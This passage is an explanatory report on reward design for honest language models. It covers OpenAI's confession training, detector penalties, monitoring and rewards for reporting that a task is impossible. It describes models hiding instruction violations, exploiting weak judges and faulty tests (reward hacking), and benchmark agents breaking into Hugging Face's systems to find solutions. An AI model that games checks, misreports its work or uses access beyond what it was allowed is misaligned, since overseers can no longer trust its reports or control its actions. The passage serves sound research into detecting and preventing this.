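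RLCR works because a simple formula makes the same policy best for both aims. Such a formula is harder to find for admissions of misconduct. If a model breaks an instruction and the reward for its answer doesn't reflect this, admitting the violation could lower its total reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to reward the answer and the admission separately.

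After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession. The model lists the instructions and aims that its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score affects only the confession, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the main answer.

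Suppose an answer that secretly breaks an instruction earns a reward of 1, and an honest report earns 0.5. If admitting the violation cancelled the reward for the answer, the model would earn 0.5 by admitting it and 1 by staying silent. With separate rewards, it keeps the 1 and earns another 0.5 for the honest report. Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line that lets people report themselves and keep what they gained.

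In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the length requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, in which case the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher. For example, if half of the answers had broken an instruction, the model would have failed to confess 8.8% of the violations. OpenAI says most failures to confess happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

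Another experiment used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The main model learned to exploit the weak judge, so its answers appeared to improve while a stronger judge rated them as getting worse. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, and they eventually disclosed nearly all the model's violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that satisfies the judge. This may not hold for every model or judge, and OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

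Confessions don't remove the reward for breaking an instruction. In the example above, a model that followed the instruction and reported this accurately would also earn 1.5, so the confession reward gives it no reason to prefer following the instruction over breaking it. Developers can use confessions to find faults, but they must change the main reward to correct them. Even with separate rewards, training on the answer may affect the confession, and vice versa, because the same network writes both. For the same reason, the reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality affected answers outside that setting.

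### Alternatives to penalising what a detector finds

Developers can also lower the reward when a detector, often another model, finds a violation. If the detector is imperfect, this penalty can favour violations that it misses. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a simple mathematical model to compare penalties with other ways of changing the reward. Nobody has yet tested the model's main predictions on language models.

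Penalties don't always backfire. Hochberg reanalysed published training runs that rewarded coding models for passing a visible test and used a detector's score as a penalty. Because a model could pass the visible test without solving the problem, further tests checked its programs. The table shows how often the pass rate on the visible test exceeded the pass rate on all the tests by more than 30 percentage points.

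| Weight on the penalty | Runs with a gap above 30 points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 46 of 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 31 of 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 13 of 90 | 14% |

Large gaps were less common in runs with larger penalties. But a low detector score was not good evidence that a model solved the problems properly, because 75 of the 119 penalised runs with low scores still had gaps of more than 10 points.

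Hochberg recommends first trying to remove the reward for the violation. If a coding model earns points by exploiting a faulty test, the developer can repair the test, prevent the model from editing it, or grade the program with tests the model never sees. A violation then earns nothing, whether or not the detector flags it. Wen and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this advice: models trained on all the programming tests produced more correct programs and misled people less than models trained on only the two simplest tests. However, developers can repair only the faults they know about.

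The reward can also give credit for an honest report that a task can't be done. A model that earns points only for success gets nothing for correctly recognising an impossible task. This problem became more urgent in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for solutions. According to Hochberg, the benchmark had 898 tasks, and the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

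If reports earn too much, however, a model may claim that difficult tasks are impossible. Hochberg's model therefore assumes that the developer checks some of the reports and pays nothing for false ones. The expected payment for a report is

r × [1 − σ × (1 − w)]

Here r is the payment, σ is the share of reports that the developer checks, and w is the probability that the task is impossible. If solving a task earns 1 and takes effort worth 0.2, honest work has an expected value of 0.8 × (1 − w). The table compares that value with a payment of 0.5 for reports.

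| Chance that the task is impossible | Honest work | Report, none checked | Report, half checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Without checks, the model gives up on a task that has a 60% chance of being possible. If the developer checks half of the reports, the model attempts that task and still reports tasks that are probably impossible.

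The reward for reporting a task as impossible must also be higher than what a violation would earn, which may be almost as much as solving the task. But if reports earned 0.9 and nobody checked them, the model would do best to report every task as impossible, so a high reward requires more checks. The developer also may not know how high the reward needs to be, because the detector's results don't show what it misses.

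The timing of the reward for honest reports could also matter. In Hochberg's simulations of a single neural network, rewarding these reports from the start of training made them the usual response to impossible tasks in nearly all runs. Introducing the reward at the same time as the penalty often failed to do this. Since the July incident, OpenAI has been expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

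A third option is to leave the detector's result out of the reward. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring meant to let people intervene before an incident gets worse. Hochberg reports that when these monitors flag an answer during training, OpenAI keeps the answer in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged. This avoids training the model to evade the monitors, so their flags stay more informative. But if the flagged behaviour earned a high reward, training continues to reinforce it until the developer fixes the task or changes the reward in some other way.

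Developers who do use a detector in training can keep a second one out of training. If the first detector finds fewer violations but the second finds as many as before, the problem probably remains. Hochberg warns that this comparison works only if the detectors don't miss the same violations and the developer knows both error rates.
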